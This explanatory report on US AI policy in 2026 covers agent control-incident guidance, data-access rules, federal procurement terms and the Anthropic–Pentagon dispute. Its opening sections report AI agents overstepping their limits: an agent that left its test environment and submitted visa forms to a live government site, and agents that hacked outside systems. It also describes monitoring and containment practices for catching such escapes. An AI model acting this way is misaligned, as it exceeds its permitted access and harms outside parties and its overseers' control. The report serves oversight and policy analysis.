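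The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. An example might be an agent that tries to reach a forbidden website but fails because the network blocks it. Near-misses are worth recording because they are probably more common than control incidents and can show which safeguards are under strain.

The ten practices follow the five stages of managing an incident. The last column of the table applies them to the visa applications.

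| Stage | Practices | What they would mean in the visa case |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls; 2. Build organisational and staff readiness | Let the agent reach the practice form and nothing else; rehearse what staff would do if it got out |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Validate and secure the monitors | Raise an alarm at the first submission to a live government website, and check beforehand that the alarm works |
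| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence; 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Keep a record of every submission and stop the agent |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Close the route to the live website before running the test again |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. Notify government; 10. Share information publicly | Contact the State Department, inform the federal agencies and publish an account |

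The advice under the first practice includes telling agents clearly what the task includes and what is off limits, restricting network access to a list of approved addresses where possible, building a way to stop an agent quickly, and assuming that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the developer's security. The last point qualifies Thallam's argument. The precautions may be old, but an agent that keeps looking for gaps can make a small mistake in applying them much more damaging.

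The second practice is for companies to open a channel for outsiders to report incidents to them. Such a channel could have helped in Philadelphia, where the police might have questioned the tip before Anthropic found it. The practice also includes working with independent auditors and evaluators, which is part of the accord too.

### What a company should tell the government

According to Hoefer, the guidance gives companies a way to tell NIST, the NSA and CISA about both incidents and near-misses. It also asks them to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and write an after-action report. A company that has done this could tell the government:

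- what the agent did and which limit it crossed
- whom it affected
- when it happened and when the company noticed
- why it happened and what the company has changed

The agencies have not settled how serious an event must be before a company should follow every practice. They ask each company to set its own criteria for scoring severity, and they list severity scores as a subject for future work. Until there is a common scale, two companies could describe similar events differently, which would make their reports hard for officials to compare.

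The visa applications meet nearly every part of the definition. An agent acted without instructions from Anthropic or an attacker, and it left the practice environment that defined its task. The guidance mentions unauthorised interactions with external parties as one form of control incident, so the agent need not have hacked anything.

Only the word "significant" is in doubt. The applications were incomplete and the State Department processed none of them, so someone at Anthropic could have dismissed them as a failed test. But the agent submitted forms to a government system 20 times, and a reporting scheme that missed this would probably miss early signs of worse behaviour. Hoefer also thinks the case looks a lot like a control incident.

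The gap between May and August is more worrying than any single application. If Anthropic noticed the first submissions in May, it should have fixed the containment before continuing, as the seventh practice now advises. If it did not notice them, its monitoring was inadequate. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the episode, but prompt detection in May could have prevented the August applications.

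### Should companies that report get protection?

In November the Force softened its approach by urging federal agencies to limit regulatory liability, for 12 months and possibly longer, for companies that voluntarily report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Officials reportedly said existing standards for regulatory action might be outdated and could discourage companies from sharing information.

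This account needs some caution because Emergent is a software company and its article also says that Nvidia had ousted Jensen Huang. Three weeks later, Faisal still described Huang as Nvidia's chief executive. If the account is right, the Force has made a recommendation, and each agency will decide whether and how to follow it.

The argument for relief is that an honest report can be used against the company that writes it. A good report explains what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it. Hoefer points out that this information helps people trying to prevent the next incident, but also helps a regulator, prosecutor or plaintiff build a case. A company that fears this may write less down, or send the government a short, carefully worded notice that nobody can learn from. GovAI, a think tank on AI governance, has also recommended finding ways to encourage early and candid reports.

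The relief would remove only part of this fear, because federal agencies can't protect a company from private lawsuits or state law. OpenAI already faces a class action in a California court over the Hugging Face hack. The plaintiffs allege that the hack violated a state computer fraud law and that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying the agents acted autonomously.

Companies may also have had little federal liability to begin with, because the main hacking statute requires intent. Fischer and Presta add that nobody is clearly responsible when an AI system acts by itself. If they are right, the government is offering to waive penalties it could rarely have imposed, and companies would gain little by reporting.

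Fischer and Presta object mainly that the current arrangements let companies decide how, when and what to report. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared its early findings sooner. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and only did so when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

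No federal law clearly requires companies to report such events. California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Its definition is narrow, and Fischer and Presta write that no breakout so far has clearly met it. The voluntary federal practices therefore cover more incidents than California's mandatory rule.

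OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack to the European Union's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The AI Office had the legal power to demand more than OpenAI had chosen to send, and the Super Intelligence Force has no known power to do that. The European rule also has gaps, because it remains unclear whether EU law required OpenAI to report the hack at all.

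The objection about company discretion seems stronger than the case for the relief the Force has reportedly proposed. Leniency can improve reports from companies that already intend to report, but it does little about a company that prefers to stay silent and expects nobody to find out. Mandatory reporting and leniency can be combined, however. US aviation rules require accidents to be reported, and let pilots avoid penalties for lesser, unintentional mistakes if they report them promptly. AI companies could similarly be required to report incidents that affect outsiders, and be protected when they volunteer information about near-misses.

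Agencies could protect a company that files a report by promising not to use the report as evidence against it, while remaining free to investigate the incident by other means. Or they could forgive the underlying conduct, but then a developer that had ignored its staff's security warnings might escape federal penalties by filing a report. The first kind of protection would encourage honesty with much less loss of accountability, but it is unclear from the account of the November meeting which kind the Force has in mind.

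## What do the orders require companies to do with data?

Executive Order 14117, which Biden signed in February 2024, is the only order in force that sets binding limits on how AI developers handle data. It restricts six countries' access to Americans' sensitive personal data and applies to every American company, whether or not it builds AI. The specific terms that protect material companies hand over for government testing are secret. A plan to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers never took effect.

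| Data | Binding in early December 2026 | Proposed or left to agencies | Lapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans' personal data | Justice Department rule under order 14117 | Nothing further known | Consumer bureau's proposed limits on data brokers |
| Models and records given to the government | General laws on trade secrets and public records | Protective terms in the unpublished August 2026 framework | Reporting duty under the 2023 order |
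| Records about cloud customers | No general duty to identify or report them | Identity checks on foreign customers | Reports on foreign customers who train large models |

### Whose access the data rule limits

Biden's *Executive Order 14117* (White House, 2024) relied on IEEPA and widened a national emergency that Trump had declared in 2019. The Attorney General then had to write the detailed rules. The Department of Justice published them as *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) in the last weeks of Biden's presidency, and Trump let them take effect on 8 April 2025. *DOJ Regulation to Protect Americans' Personal Data Takes Effect* (Baker, Palmieri and Bryant, 2025) calls this a show of continuity between the two administrations.

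The six "countries of concern" are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba, according to *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule*, a guide from the CU Anschutz medical campus in Colorado. The rule also limits access by "covered persons", who include foreign companies based in or organised under the laws of one of these countries, foreign companies at least half owned by those companies or by the countries' governments, and foreign individuals who work for any of these companies or governments or live mainly in one of the countries. The Justice Department can also designate others by name.

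For individuals, the rule depends more on residence than on citizenship. A Chinese citizen who works in San Francisco counts as a US person, and a Russian citizen living in France is generally not a covered person. The rule is much easier for a developer to manage than the June 2026 export letter to Anthropic, which covered foreign nationals wherever they were.

### How much data triggers the rule

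The rule applies to "bulk" personal data, and the threshold for "bulk" depends on how sensitive the data is. The last column of the table gives examples of data an AI company might hold.

| Type of data | Applies above | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people | DNA sequences for training a biological model |
| Other human 'omic data, such as data on proteins | 1,000 people | Protein measurements from patients |
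| Biometric identifiers | 1,000 people | Voice prints that recognise users |
| Precise geolocation (within 1,000 metres) | 1,000 devices | Location data from a phone app |
| Personal health data | 10,000 people | Medical records |
| Personal financial data | 10,000 people | Bank statements that users upload |
| Covered personal identifiers | 100,000 people | Names and email addresses linked to IP addresses |

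A company has to add up everything it has shared with the same foreign party over the previous 12 months. If a dataset combines several types of data, the lowest threshold applies, so medical records that include voice prints count as bulk above 1,000 people. Certain government-related data, such as the location of people at sensitive sites, has no minimum.

The rule covers data "regardless of whether the data is anonymized, pseudonymized, de-identified, or encrypted", so removing names does not exempt a dataset. The Justice Department is concerned that countries with strong AI and large stores of other data could identify the people in the records.

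A company with hundreds of millions of chatbot users almost certainly holds enough data to exceed several thresholds. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and debts, and their accounts link names to email and IP addresses. But the rule excludes "personal communications" that transfer nothing of value, and a developer might argue that this covers some conversations. That argument would be weak for a paid service that stores chats and trains on them, though the rule does not settle the question.

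The rule also excludes information that is lawfully available in public records or widely distributed media, including open-access repositories. This exclusion matters more for training, because it should cover much of the text that developers collect from the public web. Developers are most likely to have trouble with data that they license, buy or collect from their own users.

### What companies may not do, and what they may do with safeguards

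A US company may not knowingly sell or license bulk sensitive data to a country of concern or a covered person. The rule calls this data brokerage. It also bans giving either one access to bulk genomic and similar biological data under any kind of agreement. "Knowingly" includes cases where the company should have known.

Other deals are "restricted", meaning a company can go ahead if it meets security requirements written by CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. These deals are agreements with vendors, employees and investors that give a covered person access to the data.

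CISA requires companies to secure both their systems and the data itself. Securing systems includes keeping an inventory of equipment, controlling who can log in and keeping access records. To protect the data, companies must use some combination of masking, encryption and similar techniques so that a covered person can't see it in a form that identifies anyone. They may not substitute their own safeguards. In one of the rule's examples, a business uses different controls that it believes are good enough, and its deal becomes a prohibited transaction.

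Since October 2025, companies with restricted deals have also had to run a compliance programme, have an independent audit every year, and keep records for ten years. These audits have a clearer purpose than those in the September 2026 accord because the auditor has a government standard to check against.

### A labelling contract, step by step

Suppose a California developer has a training set with the health records of 12,000 Americans. It wants to pay an outside firm to label the records, for example by marking which passages describe a diagnosis. The firm is incorporated in Singapore, and a company based in Shenzhen owns 60% of it.

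1. The data is covered, because 12,000 people is more than the 10,000-person threshold for health data.
2. The labelling firm is a covered person, because a Chinese company owns at least half of it. At 40%, ownership alone would not make it one.
3. The contract is a vendor agreement, so it is restricted but not banned. If the developer sold the records to the firm instead, that would be prohibited data brokerage.
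4. The developer must meet CISA's requirements before the firm gets access, and must have the arrangement audited.

The fourth step is the hard one because labellers need to read what they label. The developer could probably remove names, dates and other identifying details and still get useful labels for diagnoses. The rule still covers de-identified records, but removing the identifiers helps the developer meet the conditions for sharing them. If the work required full records, the developer would need a different vendor or a licence from the Justice Department.

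The developer could also stay below the threshold by sending fewer records, such as a batch covering 9,000 people. But a second batch covering 2,000 others within 12 months would bring the total to 11,000, which is over the threshold. If the files included genome sequences for more than 100 people, the developer could not share those sequences with this firm even with CISA's safeguards.

If the developer ignored the rule on a contract worth $2 million, it could face a civil penalty under IEEPA of up to $4 million, twice the contract's value. Wilful violations can also be crimes.

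The rule leaves a gap when vendors subcontract. Suppose the developer hired a labelling firm in a third country, and the firm was not a covered person. If the firm then gave the records to a worker living in China without the developer's knowledge, the developer's contract with the firm would not be restricted. By contrast, a company that sells data to a foreign buyer outside the six countries must forbid resale to them by contract and report known or suspected breaches within 14 days. The rule sets no matching requirements for vendor contracts, even though labelling firms often rely on large, scattered workforces. A developer that arranged the subcontracting to get around the rule would still be breaking it.

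### Models trained on covered data

Training a model on bulk health records does not in itself violate the rule if no covered person gets access to the records. But a company could violate it if the model can reveal information from them to such a person.

The Justice Department gives the example of a chatbot developed in the United States by a subsidiary of a company from a country of concern. The chatbot can reproduce Americans' health data from its training set, and the subsidiary sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent. This is prohibited data brokerage, even though the licence doesn't mention the data, because the subsidiary knew or should have known that customers could extract it. The reasoning doesn't depend on who owns the developer, so it would also apply to an American-owned company selling the same chatbot to customers in China.

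In a second example, a gambling company has an advertising algorithm trained on personal identifiers. Another firm licenses the algorithm so that the firm's foreign parent can extract the identifiers. The Justice Department treats this as evasion.

Language models can reveal sensitive data they were trained on. In 2023, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got ChatGPT to output pieces of its training data, including people's contact details, by asking it to repeat a single word forever. A careful developer would test whether its model reproduces sensitive records and, if it does, either fix the problem or keep covered persons from using the model. The rule does not prescribe such a test or state how often a model must leak data before the developer should know about it.

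It is also unclear how the rule applies to open-weight models. Data brokerage means a sale, a licence or a "similar commercial transaction", and a developer that gives its weights away might argue that it has made none. That would be odd, since anyone who downloads the weights can search them for personal data for as long as they like.

### Status and enforcement

The rule remains in force. The eCFR, the online version of the federal code, still listed all of the rule's definitions in July 2026 under *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data*, and nothing since then appears to have repealed the rule. The Justice Department gave companies an initial grace period. According to Orrick's *DOJ begins enforcement of its Data Security Program* (2025), it did not prioritise civil cases about violations before 8 July 2025 if companies were making good-faith efforts to comply.

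Jenner & Block's *Myth Busters* warns companies not to assume that the Justice Department will leave the rule unenforced. The law firm points to a compliance guide, more than 100 published answers to common questions, and a promise by Todd Blanche, then Deputy Attorney General, that foreign adversaries would find it "a lot harder" to get Americans' data. This evidence shows that officials took the rule seriously in 2025, but law firms sell compliance advice and so have an interest in stressing the risk. No AI developer appears to have been publicly penalized under the rule by early December 2026.

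Another part of Biden's order, which encouraged the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to act against data brokers, has lapsed. The bureau proposed a rule in December 2024 but withdrew it in May 2025.

### What protects the models that companies submit for testing?

A developer that submits a model under the June 2026 order gives the government access to one of its most valuable assets. The order's text on the White House website makes this access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but does not define them. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the framework was supposed to supply the details, but the White House has not published it, so outsiders can't check whether it does.

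It is unclear whose employees would face the limits on access that Mitchell reported. Nolan took them to be the developer's own, which would be a serious burden in the month before a release, when engineers are usually still fixing problems. The order's wording fits government staff better, because it attaches the insider-risk requirement to the government's access.

It is also unclear whether the government receives a copy of the weights or uses the model through the company's servers. The second option is safer for the developer, which can watch what testers do and cut off their access. But the NSA might prefer to run the model on its own machines so that the company can't see its classified tests.

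The limit on use may matter most because a model that can find software flaws for a test can also find them for an intelligence operation, and the NSA does both kinds of work. Three days after the order, Trump told national security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. Without a clear limit, agencies could take a copy provided for a 30-day test and use it in their regular work for free.

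### Trade secrets and public-records requests

Several general laws protect what companies submit, whatever the framework contains. Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In 2019 the Supreme Court made the exemption easier to use by ruling that a company no longer has to show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm. The exemption applies if the company normally keeps the information private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

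Agencies usually have to tell a company before they release its commercial information, so that the company can object. If the agency decides to release the information anyway, the company can ask a court to stop it. The Trade Secrets Act also makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority.

The government has already used these protections for AI companies. In October, it refused a request from Protect Democracy and withheld 30 records, 28 of which were messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners cleared for early access to a model. Bot Mutiny reports that officials cited Exemption 4 because the names came from confidential customer lists sent to the National Cyber Director's office. They also cited national security and a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information.

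The Exemption 4 claim is plausible, since companies often keep customer lists secret. It is weaker if a company or its customers have already announced the partnership. The claim under the 2015 law is harder to assess, because that law mainly protects technical information about threats and defences, and a customer list doesn't obviously qualify.

The messages are dated from 25 June to 17 September 2026, so officials were still writing to labs about approved partners well after the GPT-5.6 preview ended. The index does not identify the models or companies involved.

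### What stays exposed

Public-records exemptions stop outsiders from demanding a document, but they don't prevent agencies from sharing it with each other or Congress from asking for it. Information a developer offers about its model could also prompt a regulator to investigate, unless the framework's limits on use prevent this.

The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could also make those systems a target for hackers. The Treasury, one of the departments leading the June framework, disclosed in December 2024 that Chinese state-backed hackers had broken into some of its workstations. Officials could reduce the risk by keeping as little data as possible and deleting it when a review ends, but the order does not require deletion.

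A developer whose secrets leaked would have limited remedies. It could not sue under the June order, which creates no enforceable rights, or under the Trade Secrets Act. It might seek compensation under the Constitution's ban on taking private property without payment. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property, but the outcome depended heavily on whether the government had promised confidentiality when the company submitted them. Whether a developer gets any money could therefore depend on the exact wording of the secret framework.

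The confidentiality rules were clearer for reports under Biden's 2023 order, including those on the security of model weights, because the Defense Production Act restricts disclosure of information the government collects under it. Mondaq noted that the June order left safeguards for weights and trade secrets to be settled during implementation. Developers that have seen the framework may be satisfied with those safeguards, but their customers and investors have no way to assess them.

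### The plan to identify foreign cloud customers

Foreign developers can rent advanced chips in American data centres instead of buying them. In January 2021, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers. He was mainly concerned about hackers who rented American servers to hide their location. Biden's 2023 order added a requirement to report foreign customers who trained large AI models.

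The Commerce Department combined the two in a rule it proposed in January 2024. Cloud providers would have had to collect details such as a foreign customer's name, address, means of payment and IP addresses, and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to report training runs for large models that could help with cyberattacks. The interim test in Biden's order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster above the reporting threshold.

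The plan would have covered all foreign customers, not only those from rival countries. For example, it would have required a report if a French company trained a sufficiently large model in Virginia. A rule limited to rival countries would be easy to evade, because a Chinese developer could rent computing power through a subsidiary in France.

A customer could also have avoided the threshold by splitting the work between providers. If it had run 6 × 10^25 operations with each of two providers, neither would have seen a run above the threshold, although the total would have been 1.2 × 10^26. Training one model across two companies' data centres is slow and awkward, so the threshold would still have covered the simplest cases.

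The department does not appear to have finished the rule by early December 2026. When Trump revoked the 2023 order, he also ended its instruction to collect reports on AI training. His own 2021 order and the emergency it relies on remained in effect, so the department could still finalize the identity checks.

Export controls fill a small part of the gap. In May 2025, BIS warned cloud providers that they may need a licence if they know a customer will train a model for certain weapons or military-intelligence uses in countries such as China. But a provider that has never checked a customer's identity may know very little about that customer, which was the reason for proposing identity checks.

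### What the orders leave to the companies

No order requires a developer to publish the sources of its training data, get users' consent before training on their conversations, or delete those conversations after a set time. Order 14117 controls who can see sensitive data but doesn't restrict what an American company does with it within the United States. California and the European Union do require developers to publish some information about their training data.

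Developers therefore set most of the rules for users' chats in their own terms. Under the terms in force in late 2025, OpenAI could train on conversations from its consumer products unless the user opted out, and did not train on business customers' data by default. Anthropic had not trained on most consumer chats, but in August 2025 it began asking users whether it could, and extended storage from 30 days to up to five years for those who agreed.

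No presidential order prevented that change, which increased the amount of sensitive data the company could hold and so made the limits on foreign access more important. The FTC is the main federal check on such terms. It can act if a company breaks its promises, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises but not to make strong ones. In 2021, it made the photo app Everalbum, which had misled its users, delete models built with their pictures.

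Developers' security policies go further than the orders in some respects. OpenAI moved to block access to its developer service from China in July 2024, nine months before the Justice Department's data rule took effect. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped selling to companies more than half owned by firms from places it does not serve, such as China. It cited the risk that foreign governments could compel such companies to cooperate. The Justice Department rule has a similar ownership test, but it limits who can see Americans' data, not who can use a developer's models.

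There is little evidence that the rule changed which vendors or staff developers use. Microsoft stopped using engineers in China to support the Defense Department's cloud systems in July 2025, soon after the rule's grace period ended. The rule might lead to this kind of staffing decision, but Microsoft acted after the news organisation ProPublica exposed the practice. Frontier developers rarely name their labelling contractors, and a contract that a compliance team rejected leaves no public trace, so the rule could have influenced their choices without outsiders noticing.

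## What must companies accept to sell AI to the government?

Companies that sell AI to federal agencies must accept contract terms on political neutrality, documentation and government data. Some of these terms come from Trump's orders, and others from the agencies buying the AI. A company that rejects them breaks no law and normally loses only the contract. Anthropic faced much larger losses in early 2026, after it refused to let the Defense Department use its models for every lawful purpose. The department labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic's two lawsuits over the label have so far had different results.

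### The two principles of the "woke AI" order

Trump signed executive order 14319 on 23 July 2025. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) opens by citing his general authority under the Constitution and the laws without naming a statute, which is enough for an order about what agencies buy.

The order sets two principles for large language models. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into the models' answers.

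The ban on building in such judgements exempts those that the user asked for or can readily see. A developer that secretly told its model to criticise one party would break the rule, but might not if it published the instruction where users could find it. The ban also covers only judgements built in "intentionally", and a model can pick up a political slant from its training data without anyone at the company choosing it.

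The order cites, as one example of the problem, an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including Vikings and the Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures. But it defines a large language model as one that produces text. Agencies have to use the guidance for image tools only "where practicable".

### What vendors must disclose

The White House budget office, OMB, turned the principles into purchasing rules in December 2025. Its director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to request four things whenever they seek to buy a language model:

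- an acceptable use policy, which explains what customers may and may not do with the model
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises training, known risks and test scores
- guides or tutorials for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

Frontier developers already publish most of this, so the burden on them is light. It is also weak evidence of neutrality, because an acceptable use policy limits what customers do, and an agency can learn almost nothing from it about whether the model treats political parties fairly.

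An agency that wants more assurance can request further information listed in Vought's memorandum, including the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives its model), the kinds of output that filters block, and the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests. It can also ask about training done abroad and about changes made to comply with any government's rules other than federal ones, which could include those of California or the European Union. Vought issued the memorandum on the day Trump signed his order against state AI laws.

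Vendors can usually keep their model weights and other sensitive technical data private, although Vought told agencies to avoid demanding these only "where practicable". The memorandum doesn't require vendors to hand over the training data itself either. If an agency buys through a reseller, how much it learns depends partly on what the original developer is willing to share.

The rules do not apply to national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or military command, though Vought encouraged agencies to follow them there. They also exclude models that agencies get free under an open-source licence, and AI that a contractor happens to use for its own paperwork.

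Agencies must put the terms in new contracts and should add them to existing ones where practicable, before any extension at the latest. A vendor that breaks the terms gets a reasonable period to fix the problem before the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model, as the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) notes.

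A company would risk more by lying about its compliance than by failing to comply. Vought's memorandum tells agencies to identify the relevant terms as "material" to payment. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim about something material to payment can owe three times the government's losses. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

### The argument over the neutrality test

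Supporters of the test have a good basic point. The government has to choose its software by some standard, and taxpayers of every party pay for it. An official who uses a model to summarise research or draft advice needs accurate answers, and may not notice if a developer has slanted them.

Critics disagree about what is wrong with it. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation calls the order's implications for Black communities "deeply concerning". The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology, so a developer could reasonably wonder whether training a model to avoid racial stereotypes counts as building in a judgement. Hickok (2026), in the legal publication Lawfare, considers OMB's version too lax because it lets vendors evaluate themselves and does little to scrutinise existing contracts.

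Testers can measure some kinds of bias. For example, they can ask a model for the best arguments for raising taxes and for cutting them, then compare the length, quality and tone of the answers. Vought gave paired questions like these as an example of a bias test. Such pairs work well for disagreements about values, but much less well when one party disputes a fact.

If a federal employee asks a model who won the 2020 presidential election, the truthful answer is Joe Biden. Trump has long disputed the result, and an official who agreed with him could report the answer as partisan. The two principles don't require the model to change its answer, but the agency would decide whether the complaint was valid.

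The disclosure rules seem fairly harmless as written, and they could help buyers. The greater danger is how an administration applies them. A vendor that depends on federal contracts might change its model to avoid complaints, even ones it could successfully contest.

### Limits on training with government data

OMB's rules on government data are clearer. Order 14179 called for revised guidance on buying AI, which OMB issued in April 2025 as *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. The guidance requires contracts to permanently bar vendors from using an agency's non-public data, or the answers a model gives the agency, to train publicly or commercially available models, unless the agency explicitly consents.

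For example, if a doctor at a veterans' hospital asks a chatbot to summarise a patient's file, the vendor can process the file but can't train its next commercial model on the file or the summary. It could still train a model for that agency alone if the contract allowed it. The limit is a small burden on developers, since the main ones already promise business customers similar treatment by default.

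### The clause that GSA proposed

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many other agencies use, has been trying to write a standard AI clause. Its first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to contracts for AI capabilities in general. It would have overridden a seller's own terms, including terms the government had already accepted, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026).

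The draft would also have given the government a licence to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". GSA published it on 6 March, a week after Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products because of a dispute over almost the same wording, which Anthropic had refused to accept. Any developer selling through these contracts could have faced the same demand.

GSA soon postponed the clause and extended the comment period to 3 April, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). On 17 June, it published a narrower version that applies when a language model processes government data. This version covers data protection, intellectual property and ethical AI development, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026).

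The June text scales back the broad licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It also lets contractors leave trade secrets out of their documentation, protects data they already owned, and caps what they would pay to remove a model from service. The government would have to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before ending a contract for cause.

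The clause could still reach developers that have no contract with the government. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that the clause's requirements pass down the whole supply chain. If a consulting firm used OpenAI's model to analyse an agency's records, the firm would need OpenAI to accept the relevant terms. A small contractor may have little power to make a frontier developer agree. If the developer refused, the contractor would have to find another model or give up the work.

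The law firm Alston & Bird describes GSA's listening session on the revised text as part of a second round of consultation. The clause was still a proposal on 20 July, when Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) reviewed it in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. GSA does not appear to have finalised it by early December 2026, so vendors' current duties to report incidents come from older contract rules. For example, defence contractors must report cyber incidents affecting certain sensitive information within 72 hours of discovering them.

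### Versions made for the government

Developers make separate products for the government, but the clearest differences concern security work, not political neutrality. Two of these products came before the neutrality order. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Gov, which agencies can run in their own cloud systems, in January 2025, and Anthropic has supplied Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, to the Defense Department since March 2025.

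*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how Claude Gov differs from Anthropic's commercial product. The policy for defence users allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic's commercial safeguards can intervene when they detect harmful activity, but Claude Gov's monitor only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see.

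In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had trouble using the commercial version of Anthropic's model because it refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix this. A public health agency plausibly has good reasons to ask questions about dangerous diseases that a developer would not want its model to answer for everyone.

There is little sign that developers have built a separate "neutral" model for agencies. Their public work on political bias covers the models everyone uses. OpenAI published its measurements in October 2025, and Anthropic released a test based on paired questions in November, a month before Vought recommended the same kind of test. The order may have encouraged this work, but companies also have commercial reasons to avoid alienating customers on either side of politics.

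### How Anthropic lost the Defense Department

Anthropic's policy for the department always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The government still gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

That autumn, the two sides began negotiating over a new military AI platform, and the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in domestic surveillance.

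On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language in all its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If the company refused, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without its limits on use. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

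Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump announced on Truth Social that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth banned military contractors from doing any business with the company. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours.

None of the measures against Anthropic was a numbered executive order. The neutrality order does not appear to have played a part in them, although Trump called the company "woke".

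| Measure | Basis | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Any lawful use" in defence AI contracts | Hegseth's memorandum on the department's purchasing | Anthropic did not challenge it |
| All agencies must stop using Anthropic | Trump's social media post | Court order stops agencies from carrying it out |
| Military contractors must cut all ties with Anthropic | Hegseth's social media post | Set aside |
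| Exclusion from national security systems | Section 3252, a defence purchasing law that Congress first passed in 2010 | Set aside |
| Exclusion from the department's supply chain | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Upheld; request for rehearing pending |

Within the government, Trump's post worked much like an order. Several agencies began cutting off Claude the same day, and the State Department's internal instructions were to cancel everything "[p]er POTUS".

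### Why the courts reached different results

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress lets only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, review exclusions under the 2018 law. Lin heard the rest of the dispute in California. She temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August.

Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a proper chance to respond. The department justified the label with a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the undersecretary who later became a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not access a model once the department had deployed it, and the government stopped relying on Michael's warning.

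Officials' behaviour also made their fear hard to believe. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally applied the label, Michael told Amodei by email that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. The government later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos.

Lin held that Anthropic had not proved its claim that Trump had no constitutional or statutory authority to tell all agencies to stop using its products. She ruled against the directive because of the government's reasons for issuing it and how it did so. She also confirmed that the department could choose another vendor.

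On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law by two votes to one. Section 3252 concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system, whereas the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that Anthropic's motives were irrelevant because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

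The majority accepted that Anthropic might have no remote switch. But it reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behaviour every time it trains a new version, and that the department will need new versions. It also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation. The two courts disagree about that reason for the exclusion.

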